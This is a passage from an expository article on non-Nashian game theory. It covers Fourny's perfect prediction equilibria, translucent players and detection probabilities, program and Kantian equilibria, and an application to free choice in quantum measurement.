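A shortcut avoids these chains. It keeps the branch that contains the player's favourite remaining outcome and deletes the others. If M is the player's highest payoff in the deleted branches, the shortcut also deletes every outcome in the kept branch that gives the player less than M. In the example, Peter's favourite outcome is the 5 on the right and M is 1, so the shortcut deletes the left branch and the 0.

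The shortcut makes it easier to see how much the procedure favours whoever moves first. Once Peter has gone right, he gets at least as much as in his *best* outcome on the left, even if Mary would have chosen his worst outcome there.

### Existence, uniqueness and Pareto-optimality

Every game of the kind Fourny and colleagues consider has exactly one PPE. To prove this, they show that elimination always leaves outcomes in exactly one branch:

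- The outcome that the current player likes best always survives, because no other branch can guarantee the player more.
- The survivors can't lie in two different branches. If they did, consider the survivor that the player likes least. Every survivor in the other branch would be better for the player, since there are no ties, so preemption would have eliminated this one.

The player's move is therefore always unique, and because the tree is finite, the moves lead to a single outcome.

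This is a stronger result than the one for games in table form. Chicken, for example, has no PTE, but it has a PPE if one driver moves first and the other sees what she does. Swerving guarantees the first driver 1, so preemption eliminates the crash, which would give her 0. With the crash eliminated, going straight guarantees her 3, so she goes straight and the other driver swerves. Backward induction gives the same answer.

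The PPE is also Pareto-optimal, for much the same reason as the PTE. The procedure eliminates an outcome only if that outcome gives the player at some decision less than they could guarantee in another branch. The PPE gives that player at least the guaranteed amount, so no eliminated outcome can be better for both players.

### When the second player loses

The PPE is Pareto-optimal, but a player can still do worse at it than at the subgame perfect equilibrium. Fourny and colleagues check all 18 games in which Peter either stops or passes the move to Mary, who then chooses between two outcomes. The two methods give the same result in 15 of them. Both players gain from the PPE in one of the other three, the assurance game. In the remaining two, Peter gains and Mary loses.

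One of those two games has the structure of extortion, although Fourny and colleagues give only the payoffs and not this story:

| Outcome | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter leaves Mary alone | 1 | 2 |
| Peter threatens Mary and she pays | 2 | 0 |
| Peter threatens Mary and she refuses | 0 | 1 |

If Peter threatens Mary, she would rather refuse than pay, so under backward induction he leaves her alone. In the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium (PPE), however, Peter threatens her and she pays. He can guarantee himself a payoff of 1 by leaving her alone, so preemption eliminates the outcome in which she refuses and he gets 0. He can then get 1 by leaving her alone or 2 by threatening her, so he threatens her.

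This is a bad result for a theory that is supposed to describe mutual foresight. If Mary had been going to refuse, Peter would have foreseen it and left her alone, and she would have got 2 instead of 0. An agent who considers how others would have reacted to her choice should therefore refuse, but the procedure eliminates refusal before it can deter Peter.

The elimination procedure for tables gives the opposite result, in which Peter leaves Mary alone. In the table version of the game, Peter chooses whether to threaten Mary, and she chooses a plan to pay or refuse if he does. Planning to refuse guarantees Mary at least 1, and leaving her alone guarantees Peter 1. These guarantees eliminate both outcomes in which he threatens her, and he leaves her alone in the two that remain. Fourny acknowledges that a tree and its corresponding table can have different solutions, and explains that the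 table does not show which moves could causally influence others.

### Newcomb's problem with visible contents

The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if and only if it has predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory* calls this equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker, because filling the box corresponds to the rescue and leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying the driver. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, even if the second is full.

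Fourny and colleagues don't analyse this version, but one can write it as a tree in which the predictor fills the second box or leaves it empty, and the agent looks and then chooses. The predictor is now a player and needs preferences, which the usual story doesn't specify. The table therefore gives two possible rankings of the outcomes for the predictor, from 3 (best) to 0 (worst).

| Outcome | Agent gets | First ranking | Second ranking |
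|---|---|---|---|
| Full, and she takes one box | $1,000,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Empty, and she takes both | $1,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Empty, and she takes one box | $0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full, and she takes both | $1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |

With either ranking, the predictor would rather be right than wrong. Under the first ranking, leaving the box empty guarantees the predictor at least 1, which eliminates the outcome where the box is full and the agent takes both. Filling the box then leads only to the predictor's favourite outcome. In the PPE, the predictor fills the box and the agent takes only that box.

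Under the second ranking, leaving the box empty again guarantees 1 and eliminates the same outcome. Filling the box then guarantees 2, which eliminates the outcome where the box is empty and the agent takes one box. Leaving it empty now leads only to 3, so the PPE is an empty box and an agent who takes both. Fourny and colleagues call such agents one-boxer rational.

The agent has the same payoffs in both cases, and the predictor foresees her choice perfectly. She gets $1,000,000 in one case and $1,000 in the other because the predictor prefers to be right about a one-boxer in the first and about a two-boxer in the second. The first ranking matches Drescher's rule, under which the predictor fills the box if the agent would then leave the $1,000. A predictor with the second ranking would leave the box empty even for her. So anyone who models a predictor as a player has to specify what the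 predictor wants, in addition to how accurate the predictions are. (Backward induction gives an empty box and an agent who takes both under either ranking.)

The second ranking also raises the question of what the agent should do if she unexpectedly finds the box full. Backward induction answers this because it assigns a choice to every decision in the tree. A PPE is only a path, so it doesn't specify choices for decisions off that path. Its assumptions rule out a full box, but the agent would still have to choose if she saw one.

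### Why shouldn't Mary cheat?

Most game theorists would object that Mary has no reason to cooperate once Peter has trusted her. His move is over, she has seen it, and she gets 2 by cheating but only 1 by cooperating.

Fourny and colleagues reply with an analogy to the grandfather paradox. If a time traveller killed his grandfather before his parent was conceived, he would never have been born and couldn't have made the trip, so no consistent history contains the killing. Likewise, none contains a rational Peter who foresees that Mary will cheat and trusts her anyway. On their account, a player like Mary therefore forbids herself to cheat.

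This shows that cheating is incompatible with perfect prediction by a rational Peter, but not why Mary should give up the extra payoff. Nothing physically prevents her from cheating, and if she does, the only consequence is that Peter's prediction was wrong. She could treat the incompatibility as a reason to doubt the prediction instead of a reason to cooperate.

The reply also faces a difficulty that Newcomb's original problem doesn't. In Newcomb's problem, each option occurs in some possible world, which is all that contingent free choice requires. But Mary can cheat only if Peter has trusted her, and a rational Peter with perfect foresight never trusts someone who will cheat. No possible world contains her cheating, so by Fourny's later definition she isn't free to do it. The counterfactual "if she had cheated, Peter would have walked away" is also odd, because she couldn't have cheated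 if he had walked away.

A natural repair is to have Mary choose a plan instead of an act. If she plans to cheat when trusted, Peter foresees this and walks away, and she gets 0. If she plans to cooperate, he trusts her and she gets 1. Both plans occur in possible worlds, and the plan to cooperate gives her more, so she has an ordinary reason to cooperate.

Fourny and colleagues can't easily adopt this repair, because they leave strategies undefined away from the path the players follow. The repair would also change their result in the extortion game, where a plan to refuse gives Mary 2 and a plan to pay gives her 0, so she should refuse. Comparing plans therefore supports the PPE in the assurance game but contradicts it in the extortion game.

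Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments for paying the driver are also about plans. They point out that followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves in advance not to take the $1,000 in Drescher's problem if they could, and hold that it is rational to act as one would have bound oneself to act. They add that predictors give more to people who predictably act this way. These arguments support keeping one's word to the driver but also refusing to pay an extortionist, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of functional decision theory resist extortion. Anyone persuaded by these arguments has a reason to cooperate in the assurance game but not to accept the PPE in general.

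### The backward induction paradox

Fourny and colleagues also argue for the PPE by pointing to a weakness in backward induction. In the Take-or-Leave game, Peter takes the first dollar because he expects Mary to take $2 if he leaves it. She would take the $2 because she expects Peter, as a rational player, to take $3 next. But if Peter leaves the first dollar, Mary has a reason to doubt his rationality, because by this argument a rational player would have taken it. If she thinks he may leave the pot again, she might leave the $2 in the hope of taking $4. In that case Peter was right to leave the first dollar, and the argument for taking it fails.

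The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* describes how Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny made this precise. In a game with three moves, the first player ends the game immediately if both players are rational and know enough about each other's rationality. This reasoning fails if the second player also knows everything that led the first player to this choice. The second player then knows he will never get to move, so if he does, he must give up some of his beliefs. Reny went further and argued that common knowledge of rationality is consistent only in trivial games, where play that follows backward induction reaches every decision.

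Others have defended backward induction. Robert Aumann stated a theorem that common knowledge of "substantive" rationality implies the backward induction solution, and Robert Stalnaker stated a theorem that it does not. A player is substantively rational if, for every decision in the tree, the player would act rationally if the game reached it. Halpern showed in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* that both theorems are correct, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret that "would" differently.

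The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example of Halpern's. Ann can end the game or pass the move to Bob, who can end it or pass it back. If he passes it back, Ann chooses between an outcome that gives each of them 3 and one that is worse for both. By backward induction, they pass and get 3 each. But suppose Ann is going to end the game at once because she knows that Bob would end it if she passed. It is also common knowledge that she would choose the good outcome if she got a second move.

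Whether Bob is rational depends on which beliefs we use to judge his plan. Aumann uses the beliefs Bob actually has. Bob knows that Ann would choose the good outcome, so his plan to end the game is irrational. Stalnaker uses the beliefs Bob would have if Ann passed. Her unexpected move might make him fear that she would choose the bad outcome, and ending the game would then be reasonable. In that case, Ann is also right to end the game at once, and the players fail to get 3 each even though their rationality is common knowledge.

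Halpern models the disagreement between Aumann and Stalnaker with a function that selects the closest state in which the game reaches a given decision. This is the same kind of function as the closest-world function in Newcomb's problem, so their dispute is also about which facts to hold fixed under a counterfactual. Stalnaker holds fixed what the players would do in the rest of the tree but allows their beliefs to change. Unlike NNDT, neither of them allows an earlier move to change because a later player would have chosen differently.

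One way to defend backward induction is to assume only that everyone will be rational from now on, whatever happened earlier. Bob can then still expect Ann to choose the good outcome even after a surprising move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this assumption becomes less plausible in games where a player makes such moves repeatedly. In a long Take-or-Leave game, for example, Mary would have to expect Peter to take the pot next time no matter how often he had left it.

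### Does the PPE avoid the paradox?

Fourny and colleagues say that the PPE avoids the paradox because it requires rationality only along the path that the players follow. The players never have to assume that everyone is rational at a decision they couldn't reach if everyone were rational. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* makes the same claim and adds that later eliminations can't invalidate earlier ones.

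This is true of the assurance and Take-or-Leave games, where Peter's fallback is to end the game himself, without anyone else having to act. It is less clear in the example with two branches. There, Peter rules out getting 0 on the right because going left would guarantee him 1. But the left branch also contains −1, and Mary chooses between the two, so going left guarantees 1 only if she wouldn't choose −1. The procedure therefore makes an assumption about what Mary would do at a decision the game doesn't reach, even though it doesn't assume she would be rational there.

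Avoiding such assumptions doesn't by itself lead to cooperation either. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) studied a family of games whose payoffs rank the outcomes in the same order as the Take-or-Leave table. He assumed only that players are rational at the decisions the game reaches, and that this is common knowledge at the start. He proved that the first player still ends the game immediately.

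His proof starts from the furthest decision that players could reach under these assumptions. The player who moves just before that decision knows that the game will go no further, and would get more by ending it one step earlier. In the Take-or-Leave game, if the players knew that Peter was going to take $5, Mary would know at $4 that leaving the pot would give her 3 instead of 4. Leaving it would be irrational, so the game can't get to $5. The same argument rules out each earlier stopping point until only the first remains. Aumann notes that the proof avoids the paradox because it doesn't depend on what players would do at decisions they don't reach. The result is specific to these games, and he says that his weaker assumption doesn't lead to backward induction in every game.

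Another reason the PPE differs from backward induction in the Take-or-Leave game is that it uses a different standard of rationality at the decisions the players do reach. By Aumann's standard, Mary acts irrationally when she leaves the $4, because she knows that taking it would give her more. Fourny and colleagues count her as rational because Peter would have prevented her from taking it. Someone who rejects that judgement can accept Aumann's proof and still avoid the paradox in this game, with Peter taking the first dollar.

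## Assuming less than perfect prediction

A player can doubt that others predict her perfectly and still think they might notice if she changed her plans. Halpern and Pass call such players translucent. They differ from the opaque players of standard game theory, whose changes of plan go unnoticed, and from the PTE's fully transparent players, who foresee one another's choices in every possible world.

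### A leak from the boardroom

Halpern and Pass begin with two firms deciding whether to sue each other. If neither sues, both get 0. Suing brings a firm a small reward r and costs the other firm a much larger penalty p. Whatever the other firm does, each firm gains r by suing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But each firm must first discuss its decision with its board, and with probability ε the decision leaks in time for the other firm to sue too.

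Suppose each firm expects the other not to sue unless it hears of a lawsuit. Not suing then yields 0, while suing yields r − εp on average, so suing is worse if εp is greater than r. With a reward r of 1 and a penalty p of 10, this holds for any leak probability ε above 10%. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

A causal decision theorist can accept this calculation, because a leak is an ordinary cause. The example conflicts with the Nash equilibrium only because the payoff table omits the leak. One could add the leak to the game as an extra move, but each firm's reaction might also leak and prompt another reaction, without limit. Halpern and Pass avoid this by using a closest-world function that specifies where the firms would end up without modelling each reaction. The function can represent any belief about how others would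 respond, including beliefs that involve no leak.

The idea is almost as old as game theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a player who "finds out" an opponent's strategy. In the 1960s, Nigel Howard gave players rules for responding to strategies, then rules for responding to those rules, and so on. Translucent players need only beliefs about what would happen if they switched strategies, not rules of this kind.

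### Rationality after a switch

To limit what translucent players might believe, Halpern and Pass assume common counterfactual belief of rationality (CCBR). A player counterfactually believes something if she believes that it would be true whichever strategy she switched to. CCBR requires that:

1. every player is rational;
2. every player counterfactually believes that all the others are rational;
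3. every player counterfactually believes that all the others meet the first two conditions, and so on without end.

Unlike the PTE's necessary rationality, CCBR does not require a player to believe that she would still be rational if she switched strategies. If she believed this of every switch, she would have to regard all her strategies as rational.

Under CCBR, a strategy is irrational only if no permitted belief about the others' responses could justify it. This happens when some other strategy *minimax-dominates* it, meaning that the other strategy's worst payoff is higher than its best. In symbols, strategy a′ minimax-dominates strategy a for player i if

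min over t of uᵢ(a′, t) > max over t of uᵢ(a, t)

where t covers every combination of the other players' remaining strategies. Ordinary dominance is easier to satisfy because it compares two strategies against one combination at a time. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting dominates cooperating in the ordinary sense. But defecting could yield as little as 1 and cooperating as much as 2, so defecting doesn't minimax-dominate cooperating.

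Halpern and Pass prove that the strategies compatible with CCBR are exactly those that survive repeated deletion of minimax-dominated strategies. The order of deletion doesn't matter, whereas the PTE procedure must finish each round before starting the next. If the other players' strategies and beliefs would have stayed the same had a player switched strategy, CCBR leaves the *rationalizable* strategies of standard game theory. These are the strategies that remain after repeatedly deleting every strategy that isn't a best reply to any belief about the others' remaining strategies.

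Fourny gives an example in which the two methods lead to different results:

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5 | 2, 3 | 4, 1 |
| B | 3, 2 | 6, 6 | 9, 7 |
| C | 5, 4 | 7, 8 | 8, 9 |

The row player gets at most 4 from A and at least 5 from C, so A is deleted first. Without A, the column player gets at most 4 from D and at least 6 from E, so D is deleted next. B then yields 6 or 9 and C yields 7 or 8, while E yields 6 or 8 and F yields 7 or 9. Neither player has a strategy whose worst payoff beats the other strategy's best, so the deletion stops with four outcomes remaining.

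The standard method goes on to delete E, because F gives the column player more than E against both B and C. The row player's best reply to F is B, which leaves only (9, 7), the game's Nash equilibrium.

Fourny argues that (7, 8), where the players choose C and E, can also be reasonable. The column player would get 9 by switching to F if the row player stuck with C. But if he thinks she would notice and switch to B, he expects only 7 from switching, so he prefers to stay with E. His belief is plausible because B is her best reply to F.

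The game has no PTE because perfect prediction rules out all four outcomes. The PTE procedure's first thresholds are 5 and 3, and its second are 6 and 7, which leaves (9, 7), (7, 8) and (8, 9). The third thresholds are 9 and 8, and no outcome meets both. Translucent players still have several reasonable ways to play the game.

Halpern and Pass show that if the players also know one another's actual strategies, the outcome must give each player at least their maximin payoff, calculated from the strategies that survive deletion. Here that payoff is 7 for both players, so the condition excludes only (6, 6). In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition allows mutual cooperation and mutual defection but excludes the outcomes in which only one player defects.

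### When the PTE fails the weaker test

Almost every PTE survives minimax deletion, but a few do not, even though CCBR assumes less than perfect prediction does. Fourny reports a computer search of about 12 million games with three strategies per player, of which 9 million had a PTE. In just over 8,000 of those, or fewer than one in a thousand, minimax deletion removed a strategy that the PTE uses. The search found no such case among games with two strategies per player. The three-strategy sample covers a tiny part of the roughly 132 billion ways to fill a three-by-three table with two strict rankings.

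The following game, constructed for illustration, is one of the exceptions:

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9 | 2, 5 | 3, 2 |
| B | 4, 3 | 7, 8 | 6, 6 |
| C | 5, 4 | 8, 1 | 9, 7 |

Minimax deletion first removes A, because A yields at most 3 while C yields at least 5. It then removes D, because D yields at most 4 while F yields at least 6. Without D, C yields at least 8 and B at most 7, so it removes B. Against C, the column player gets 7 from F and 1 from E, so it removes E, and only (9, 7) remains.

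The PTE procedure starts with thresholds of 5 and 3, which leave (7, 8), (6, 6), (5, 4) and (9, 7). In the second round, B guarantees the row player 6, and E guarantees the column player 8. Only (7, 8) meets these new thresholds, so the PTE uses B and E, two strategies that minimax deletion removed.

Fourny attributes such cases partly to the fact that minimax deletion removes whole rows and columns, while the PTE procedure removes single outcomes. This difference matters because of the two assumptions about rationality. Suppose the outcome is (9, 7) and the column player wonders what would have happened if he had chosen E. The row player's best reply to E is C, which would give the column player 1. Under CCBR he can fear that reply, because she would be acting rationally, so he stays with F.

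Under perfect prediction, the column player can't fear that the row player would answer E with C, because he would then have chosen E irrationally, knowing that it would give him 1 when D guarantees him 3. He has to be rational in every possible world, so he concludes that E would have led to (7, 8). This is hard to accept if the row player could notice his switch to E and then respond, because she would gain by playing C and his rationality wouldn't prevent it.

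Fourny proved in 2017 that the problem can't arise in symmetric games. Let s be the strategy that gives everyone the highest payoff if they all use it, and let t be any other strategy. The best payoff from s is at least what each player gets when all use s, which is at least what each gets when all use t, which is at least the worst payoff from t. So t never minimax-dominates s. Deleting a strategy for all players at once keeps the game symmetric, so the same argument applies in every round. If a symmetric game has a PTE, all players use s in it, so the PTE survives.

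### How likely detection has to be

CCBR permits both cooperation and defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Whether a player does better by cooperating depends on how likely the other player is to detect a defection. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) includes this probability in its model. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit b, while a player who defects loses nothing and gives nothing.

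The model describes a player who intends to cooperate. She believes that the other player will cooperate with probability β. She also believes that if she switched to defecting, he would detect it with probability α and defect too. Switching therefore lowers her estimate that he cooperates from β to (1 − α)β:

Cooperate: βb − c

Defect: (1 − α)βb

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if αβb ≥ c.

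Setting b to 2 and c to 1, then adding 1 to every payoff, gives the usual prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Cooperation is then worthwhile if αβ is at least 0.5.

| Probability that the other player cooperates (β) | Detection probability needed (α) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| Below 0.5 | No probability is high enough |

So cooperation in this game requires more than a slight chance of detection, but not perfect prediction. The threshold falls as the benefit grows. If b is 10 and c is 1, αβ only needs to be 0.1. The PTE is mutual cooperation in both cases.

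The same condition applies to other kinds of dependence. Let x be the probability that the other player cooperates if she does, and y the probability that he cooperates if she defects. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 2x and defecting is worth 1 + 2y, so cooperating is better when x − y is above 0.5. This difference is 0 if his choice stays fixed, αβ in the detection model, and 1 if he would certainly match her choice. In Newcomb's problem, the threshold was 0.001.

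The detection model covers only the detection of a *change* of plan, and a player who has always intended to defect has no change to reveal. Suppose that β is 0.8 and α is 0.625. A player who intends to cooperate expects 1.6, whether she cooperates or switches to defecting. A player with the same beliefs who intended to defect all along expects 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. The model therefore explains why someone would stick to a plan to cooperate, but not why she would make one. Capraro and Halpern treat cooperation as a default that people carry over from everyday life, where others often do detect their plans. NNDT doesn't need a default, because a perfect predictor would have foreseen the original intention to defect as well.

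### Larger groups

Extra players can make cooperation easier or harder. They make it easier in a public goods game with N players if each dollar in the pool pays every player a fixed amount ρ, which is less than $1. A player who switches from contributing to keeping her dollar gains 1 − ρ. But each of the other N − 1 players has probability αβ of detecting the switch and keeping a dollar he would otherwise have contributed, which loses her ρ. Contributing is therefore at least as good as keeping the dollar if αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.5, αβ must be at least 1/3 in a group of four but only 0.1 in a group of eleven.

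The pricing game, in which the cheapest firms share the sale, has the opposite result. Suppose firms can charge between $50 and $100. A firm that charges $100 earns nothing unless all the others do too. If each of the others cooperates with probability 0.9, the chance that they all do is 90% with two firms but only 48% with eight. Charging $50 guarantees a firm at least half of what it would get if all the firms charged $100. With eight or more firms, charging $100 is therefore irrational no matter how likely detection is.

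Even with two firms, α has to be about one half, because a firm that undercuts to $99 without being noticed almost doubles its earnings. Capraro and Halpern wrongly dismissed this option in the 2014 version of their paper and corrected the condition in the conference version (2016).

### Translucent equilibrium

Capraro and Halpern also define a *translucent equilibrium*, in which translucent players have correct beliefs about one another's actual strategies and some closest-world function makes every player's strategy rational. The players can hold any beliefs about what would happen if one of them switched strategies.

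For pure strategies, this means that for each strategy a player could switch to, the others must have some response that would leave her no better off than she is now. This condition holds exactly when she gets at least her maximin payoff. The translucent equilibria in pure strategies are therefore the individually rational outcomes, which are also the outcomes that survive the first round of the PTE procedure. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

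Fourny's description of the test uses the second-lowest of the strategies' worst payoffs as the threshold, instead of the highest. The two thresholds are the same when a player has two strategies, but can differ when she has three. In the last three-by-three game above, the row player's worst payoffs are 1, 4 and 5. Fourny's threshold of 4 would allow the outcome (4, 3), but no belief could make the row player's choice rational there, because C guarantees her 5. Capraro and Halpern's theorem correctly excludes this outcome.

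Every Nash equilibrium and every PTE is a translucent equilibrium. The concept is therefore useful for ruling out outcomes, but it usually leaves too many to predict what players will do.

### What else can vary with a choice

Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan (2024), in *Equilibria in multiagent online problems with predictions*, point out that players who predict one another perfectly and choose their best replies are in a Nash equilibrium. Accurate prediction alone therefore doesn't lead away from Nash equilibrium. In their model, agents rent equipment by the day or pledge money towards a shared licence. Each agent uses predictions of the others' pledges but treats those pledges as fixed. A non-Nashian theory has to let something about the other players vary with a player's choice, and existing theories disagree about what.

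Two programs that can read each other's code form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. The two programs cooperate, and a player who submitted a different one would get a payoff of at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. More generally, programs can support any individually rational outcome.

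A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the players choose programs. When one player changes his program, the other player's action can change, but the other player's program stays fixed. Fourny classifies program equilibrium as non-Nashian, but it is Nashian by the test he applies to correlated equilibrium, because the players change their programs one at a time.

Programs can also carry out threats that hurt the player who makes them, which CCBR doesn't allow. In a game from Halpern and Pass, two players each name a number, both receive the lower number, and a player who named the higher number gets an extra 0.5. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 3. Naming 1 always yields 1, and naming a higher number yields at least 1.5, so minimax deletion removes 1. Naming 2 then yields at most 2 and naming 3 at least 2.5, so both players name 3. But there is also a program equilibrium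 in which both name 2, because each program names 1 if the other program differs from it.

Richard Shiffrin and his colleagues designed the theory of **joint-selfish-rational equilibrium** for games played in turns. They imagine one person who plays every role and takes a drug that erases her short-term memory between moves. Their procedure starts from the subgame perfect equilibrium and moves up and down the game tree to look for outcomes that are better for everyone.

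If the players in the prisoner's dilemma move in turn and the second sees what the first did, backward induction leads to mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both players prefer to that, so Shiffrin's procedure should select it, although Fourny's account of the theory doesn't include this game.

The PPE for the same tree is much worse for the second player. Defecting guarantees the first player a payoff of at least 1, which eliminates the outcome where she alone cooperates and gets 0. Cooperating then guarantees her 2, which eliminates mutual defection. Defecting now leads only to the outcome where she alone defects and gets 3, which eliminates mutual cooperation. The first player therefore defects and the second cooperates anyway, as in the extortion game.

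Fourny objects that Shiffrin's theory is vulnerable to the backward induction paradox because it relies on what would happen at decisions the game doesn't reach. He also reports that Shiffrin is revising the theory because some of its predictions were unsatisfactory in practice.

Wolfgang Spohn's theory of dependency equilibrium uses conditional probabilities instead of counterfactuals. Each player estimates what the other will do given each of her own actions. Both players' estimates come from one joint probability distribution, and any action a player might take must maximise her expected payoff conditional on that action. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if each player's cooperation is strong enough evidence that the other will cooperate. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

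This applies EDT's calculation to both players at once. Bruno Salcedo based a theory of rationalizability on conditional probabilities and arrived at the same deletion of minimax-dominated strategies that Halpern and Pass independently derived from counterfactuals. One therefore can't tell from the surviving strategies whether the players reasoned from evidence or from counterfactuals.

In **Kantian equilibrium**, a concept from the economist John Roemer, each player imagines that everyone changes strategy together. In a symmetric game, each player picks the strategy she would most like everyone to use. In the prisoner's dilemma, that strategy is cooperation.

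Roemer's idea also works in some games without symmetry. Suppose people with different costs and preferences fish in the same lake. Their catches are in a Kantian equilibrium if none of them would want everyone to increase or reduce their fishing by the same percentage. Roemer presents this as a way for people who want to cooperate to decide what to do, not as a belief that others would copy them. It therefore avoids Binmore's fallacy of the twins, but it gives someone who cares only about her own payoff no reason to cooperate.

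### Choosing a solution concept

Which concept fits best depends on how a player's decision could be connected to what the others do. Program equilibrium suits software whose code can be inspected, and the detection model suits people who can estimate the chance of a leak. If nobody can estimate that chance, minimax deletion still identifies the strategies that no belief could justify. Dependency equilibrium requires players to accept evidential reasoning, and Kantian equilibrium requires them to want a rule that everyone could follow. The PTE makes the strongest assumption about prediction. It is the only one of these concepts for simultaneous games that guarantees at most one outcome when there are no ties.

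| Concept | What a player assumes | Prisoner's dilemma | Number of solutions | Relation to Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax rationalizability | The others would still be rational if she switched, but might respond differently | Both strategies survive | At least one strategy per player | Keeps every strategy used in a Nash equilibrium |
| Translucent equilibrium | A switch might be detected, and any response is possible | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection, in pure strategies | At least one, often many | Includes every Nash equilibrium |
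| Program equilibrium | The other program stays the same but can react to hers | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection | At least one, often many | Is a Nash equilibrium between programs |
| Joint-selfish-rational equilibrium | Players moving in turn can settle on an outcome that is better for all | Mutual cooperation, if they move in turn | Intended to be one | Tends to improve on the subgame perfect equilibrium |
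| Dependency equilibrium | Her action is evidence of the other player's | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection, in pure strategies | At least one, often many | Includes every Nash equilibrium |
| Kantian equilibrium | Everyone makes the same change | Mutual cooperation | At least one in a finite symmetric game | In a symmetric game, at least as good as any pure Nash equilibrium where all choose alike |
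| PTE | Everyone would still be rational and know the outcome | Mutual cooperation | One or none, without ties | May match it, improve on it or leave some players worse off |

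## Games with hidden moves and the application to quantum measurement

The PTE procedure for tables assumes that nobody sees anyone else's move, while the PPE assumes that players see every earlier move. In many games, players see some earlier moves but not others. For instance, a bidder may know who has entered an auction but not what they have bid. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* extends the PTE to such games, and Fourny has since used the extension to model experiments in quantum physics.

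### Decisions in spacetime

Fourny places each decision at a point in Minkowski spacetime, the flat spacetime of special relativity. No signal travels faster than light, so a player can observe only the decisions in her past light cone, the region from which a signal could have reached her. If no signal could pass between any two of the decisions, the game can be written as a table. If every decision lies in the past light cone of the next, it can be written as a tree in which each player observes the earlier moves. Observers moving at different speeds may disagree about which of two distant decisions came first, but they agree on whether a signal could have travelled from one to the other, so they agree on the structure of the game.

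Some decisions arise only if earlier ones went a certain way, so the model also lists the earlier actions that lead to each decision. Fourny's algorithm turns the model into a tree and groups the forks that a player can't tell apart into an *information set*. For example, suppose a customer must decide whether to pay for an opaque bag before opening it. The tree has one fork where the baker put bread in the bag and another where he didn't. She can't tell which fork she is at, so both belong to the same information set and she makes one choice for both.

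### The elimination rule

The procedure starts with all the outcomes and repeats three steps until nothing more disappears:

1. Find the information sets that the game is certain to reach, which are those that lie on the path to every surviving outcome.
2. At each of these sets, find the worst surviving payoff that each action could bring the player who moves there. The highest of these is the player's threshold.
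3. Delete every outcome that gives a player less than their threshold at any of these sets.

In symbols, player i deletes outcome z at information set I if

uᵢ(z) < max over actions a at I of [ min of uᵢ(z′) over surviving outcomes z′ that follow a ]

where the maximum covers only actions that still lead to a surviving outcome.

This invented example shows how much can depend on what a player sees. Peter and Mary have agreed to exchange sealed parcels, but Peter can cancel. If he goes ahead, each sends a full or an empty parcel without knowing which the other has sent.

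| Outcome | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter cancels | 2 | 2 |
| Both parcels are full | 3 | 3 |
| Only Peter's parcel is full | 0 | 4 |
| Only Mary's parcel is full | 4 | 0 |
| Both parcels are empty | 1 | 1 |

Suppose first that Mary hears whether Peter has cancelled before she packs her parcel. At the start, the game is certain to reach only Peter's first decision. Cancelling guarantees him 2, which eliminates the outcomes that give him 0 or 1. With those outcomes gone, going ahead guarantees him at least 3, which eliminates cancelling. In both remaining outcomes Mary sends a full parcel, and Peter gets 4 by sending an empty one and 3 by sending a full one. The PTE is therefore that Peter cheats Mary and she gets nothing.

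Now suppose Mary has to pack before she can hear from Peter. The game is then certain to reach her decision too, so she has a threshold from the start. Sending an empty parcel guarantees her at least 1, which eliminates the outcome where only her parcel is full. Peter's first threshold again eliminates the outcomes that give him 0 or 1. Only cancelling and the honest exchange are left, and Peter prefers the exchange, so both get 3.

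In both versions, Peter cancels in every Nash equilibrium. Under the PTE, Mary gets 3 if Peter's first move is hidden from her and 0 if she sees it. The version where she sees it has the same flaw as the extortion game, because Peter's first threshold eliminates the outcomes in which she sends an empty parcel before they can deter him.

In games without ties, uniqueness and Pareto-optimality hold as they do in the simpler games, and the proofs are much the same. The uniqueness argument now applies to the player at the last fork that lies on the path to every surviving outcome.

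A game with hidden moves may have no PTE, and chicken is an example. An equilibrium always exists when players see every move, because only one player at a time has a choice to make and that player's favourite outcome always survives elimination. With hidden moves, two players can eliminate each other's favourites in the same round.

### Free choice in quantum theory

Quantum theory usually gives only probabilities for the result of a single measurement. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that the theory was incomplete, and physicists have since asked whether a deeper theory could predict each result. Several theorems seem to rule this out. Renato Renner and Roger Colbeck, for example, proved in 2011 that no extension of quantum theory can improve its predictions if experimenters choose their measurements freely.

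They count a choice as free if anything correlated with it could have been caused by it. *Contingent free choice* identifies this with independent free choice, the assumption Fourny attributes to two-boxers and to Nash. If experimenters have only contingent free choice, one of the theorems' premises fails. An experimenter could still have chosen a different measurement, but nature would already have contained information about that choice too, much as Newcomb's predictor would have predicted it. Fourny credits Dupuy with suggesting a link between Newcomb's problem and quantum theory, and first presented the idea in a 2009 talk.

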